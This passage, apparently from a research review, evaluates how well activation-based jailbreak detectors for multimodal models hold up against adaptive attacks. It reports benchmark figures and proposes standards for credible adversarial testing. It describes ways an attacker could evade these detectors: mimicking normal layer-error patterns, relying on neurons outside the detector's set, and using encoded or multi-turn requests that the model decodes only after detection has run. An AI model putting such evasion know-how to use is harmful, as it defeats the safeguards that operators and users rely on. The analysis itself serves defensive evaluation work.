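Learning to Detect is stricter in this respect. It squares each layer's reconstruction error before adding the results, so an unusually low value at one layer can't cancel an unusually high one at another, and an attacker would have to make the whole pattern look normal. But in a 32-layer model the pattern has at most 32 numbers, far fewer than the image has pixels, so an image that meets all the conditions may still exist.

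Evidence that a jailbreak depends on the activations the detector uses would be a better reason to expect robustness, because an attacker who removed the signal would also stop the jailbreak. Gan and colleagues found some evidence of this when they suppressed the JailNeurons of one layer at a time on 500 successful JailbreakV attacks. The average probability that LLaVA-1.5 would answer "Sorry" rose from almost zero to between 25% and 46%, depending on the layer. Suppressing five times as many random neurons never raised it above 0.5%. The JailNeurons clearly matter, although Gan and colleagues chose them for their ability to produce this word, and the model was still more likely to answer with some other word.

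However, different attacks depend on partly different neurons. The table shows the share of JailNeurons found with JAMLLM that were also found with another attack, and the share of JAMLLM attacks caught by a detector trained on that other attack.

| Model | Training attack | JAMLLM neurons also in its set | JAMLLM attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakV | 48% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 12% | 52.4% |
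| Janus-Pro-7B | JailbreakV | 43% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | FigStep | 16% | 77.6% |

Detection was better where the overlap was larger, but JailbreakV also contains more varied attacks, and that alone could explain the better results. JAMLLM images succeed even though more than half of their neurons lie outside the JailbreakV set, so a jailbreak evidently doesn't need all the neurons a detector uses. An adaptive attack might rely on them even less.

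To measure the benefit of extra layers directly, one would run the same adaptive attack, with the same effort, against versions of a detector that read one layer, several layers and all layers. Gan and colleagues compared versions with different numbers of layers on existing attacks, but ran an adaptive attack only against the complete detector.

### Requests the model has not yet decoded

An attacker may not need to hide the signs of harm if the model hasn't yet recognised the harm when the detector takes its reading. The main example is MML, on which HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.453 for LLaVA-1.6, 0.337 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.913 for CogVLM, with SEED-Bench as the benign set. For Qwen2.5-VL, this means that if you pair a benign prompt with an MML attack, the benign prompt gets the higher score about two thirds of the time.

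A plausible explanation is that the model decodes the request while writing its answer, after HiddenDetect has run on the prompt. Whether a model decodes it sooner probably depends on the model and the encoding, which could be why CogVLM's result is so different. But CogVLM's AUROC fell to 0.694 with MM-Vet-v2 as the benign set, so its apparent success depended partly on which benign set was used.

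Other detectors did much better on MML. GradSafe's AUROC was at least 0.986 for all three models with both benign sets. Learning to Detect scored 1.000 with SEED-Bench, but 0.971, 0.936 and 0.891 with MM-Vet-v2. Its AUROC for HADES, which doesn't encrypt the request, stayed above 0.997 throughout. This supports the suspicion that this detector identifies MML partly by its unusual form, which stands out less among some benign prompts than others.

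Multi-turn attacks can create the same problem without any encoding, because their harmful purpose may not be clear from the prompt that the detector reads. RCS failed on such attacks until its training data included some.

Reading the hidden states again during the answer could help in both cases, since the model may by then have decoded the request or stated its purpose. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* mentions existing systems that monitor an answer as the model writes it, but doesn't test RCS this way. Repeated checks would take more computation, and the detector would no longer be guaranteed to act before the first word. An operator would have to hold back the text until the check was complete, or accept that users might see the start of a harmful answer.

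### What a credible test would specify

A credible test would specify the attacker's access to the model's weights and to the detector's weights, threshold and training examples. Results for several levels of access would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If real users can change both the text and the image, the attacker should be able to as well.

The test should also report how many attempts and how much computing time the attacker used, and whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the result is a poor guide to how a more patient attacker would do. The same attack should work well against the model without the detector, since a weak attack can make any detector look strong. JAMLLM meets this condition for some models. It succeeded 90.4% of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 96.4% with Janus-Pro, but only 65.7% with Qwen2-VL.

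Researchers should fix the detector's threshold before the attack and report the false positive rate at that threshold on benign prompts from several sources. A detection rate of 90.3% would be impressive at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but much less so at 39%. With LLaVA, the JailNeurons detector had a 39% false positive rate on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to provoke needless refusals.

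The main result should be the share of attempts that both evade the detector and obtain a harmful answer. Someone has to judge the content of those answers, since searching for refusal phrases isn't enough. Also reporting the share that evade the detector and the share that obtain a harmful answer separately would show whether hiding from the detector makes the jailbreak less effective.
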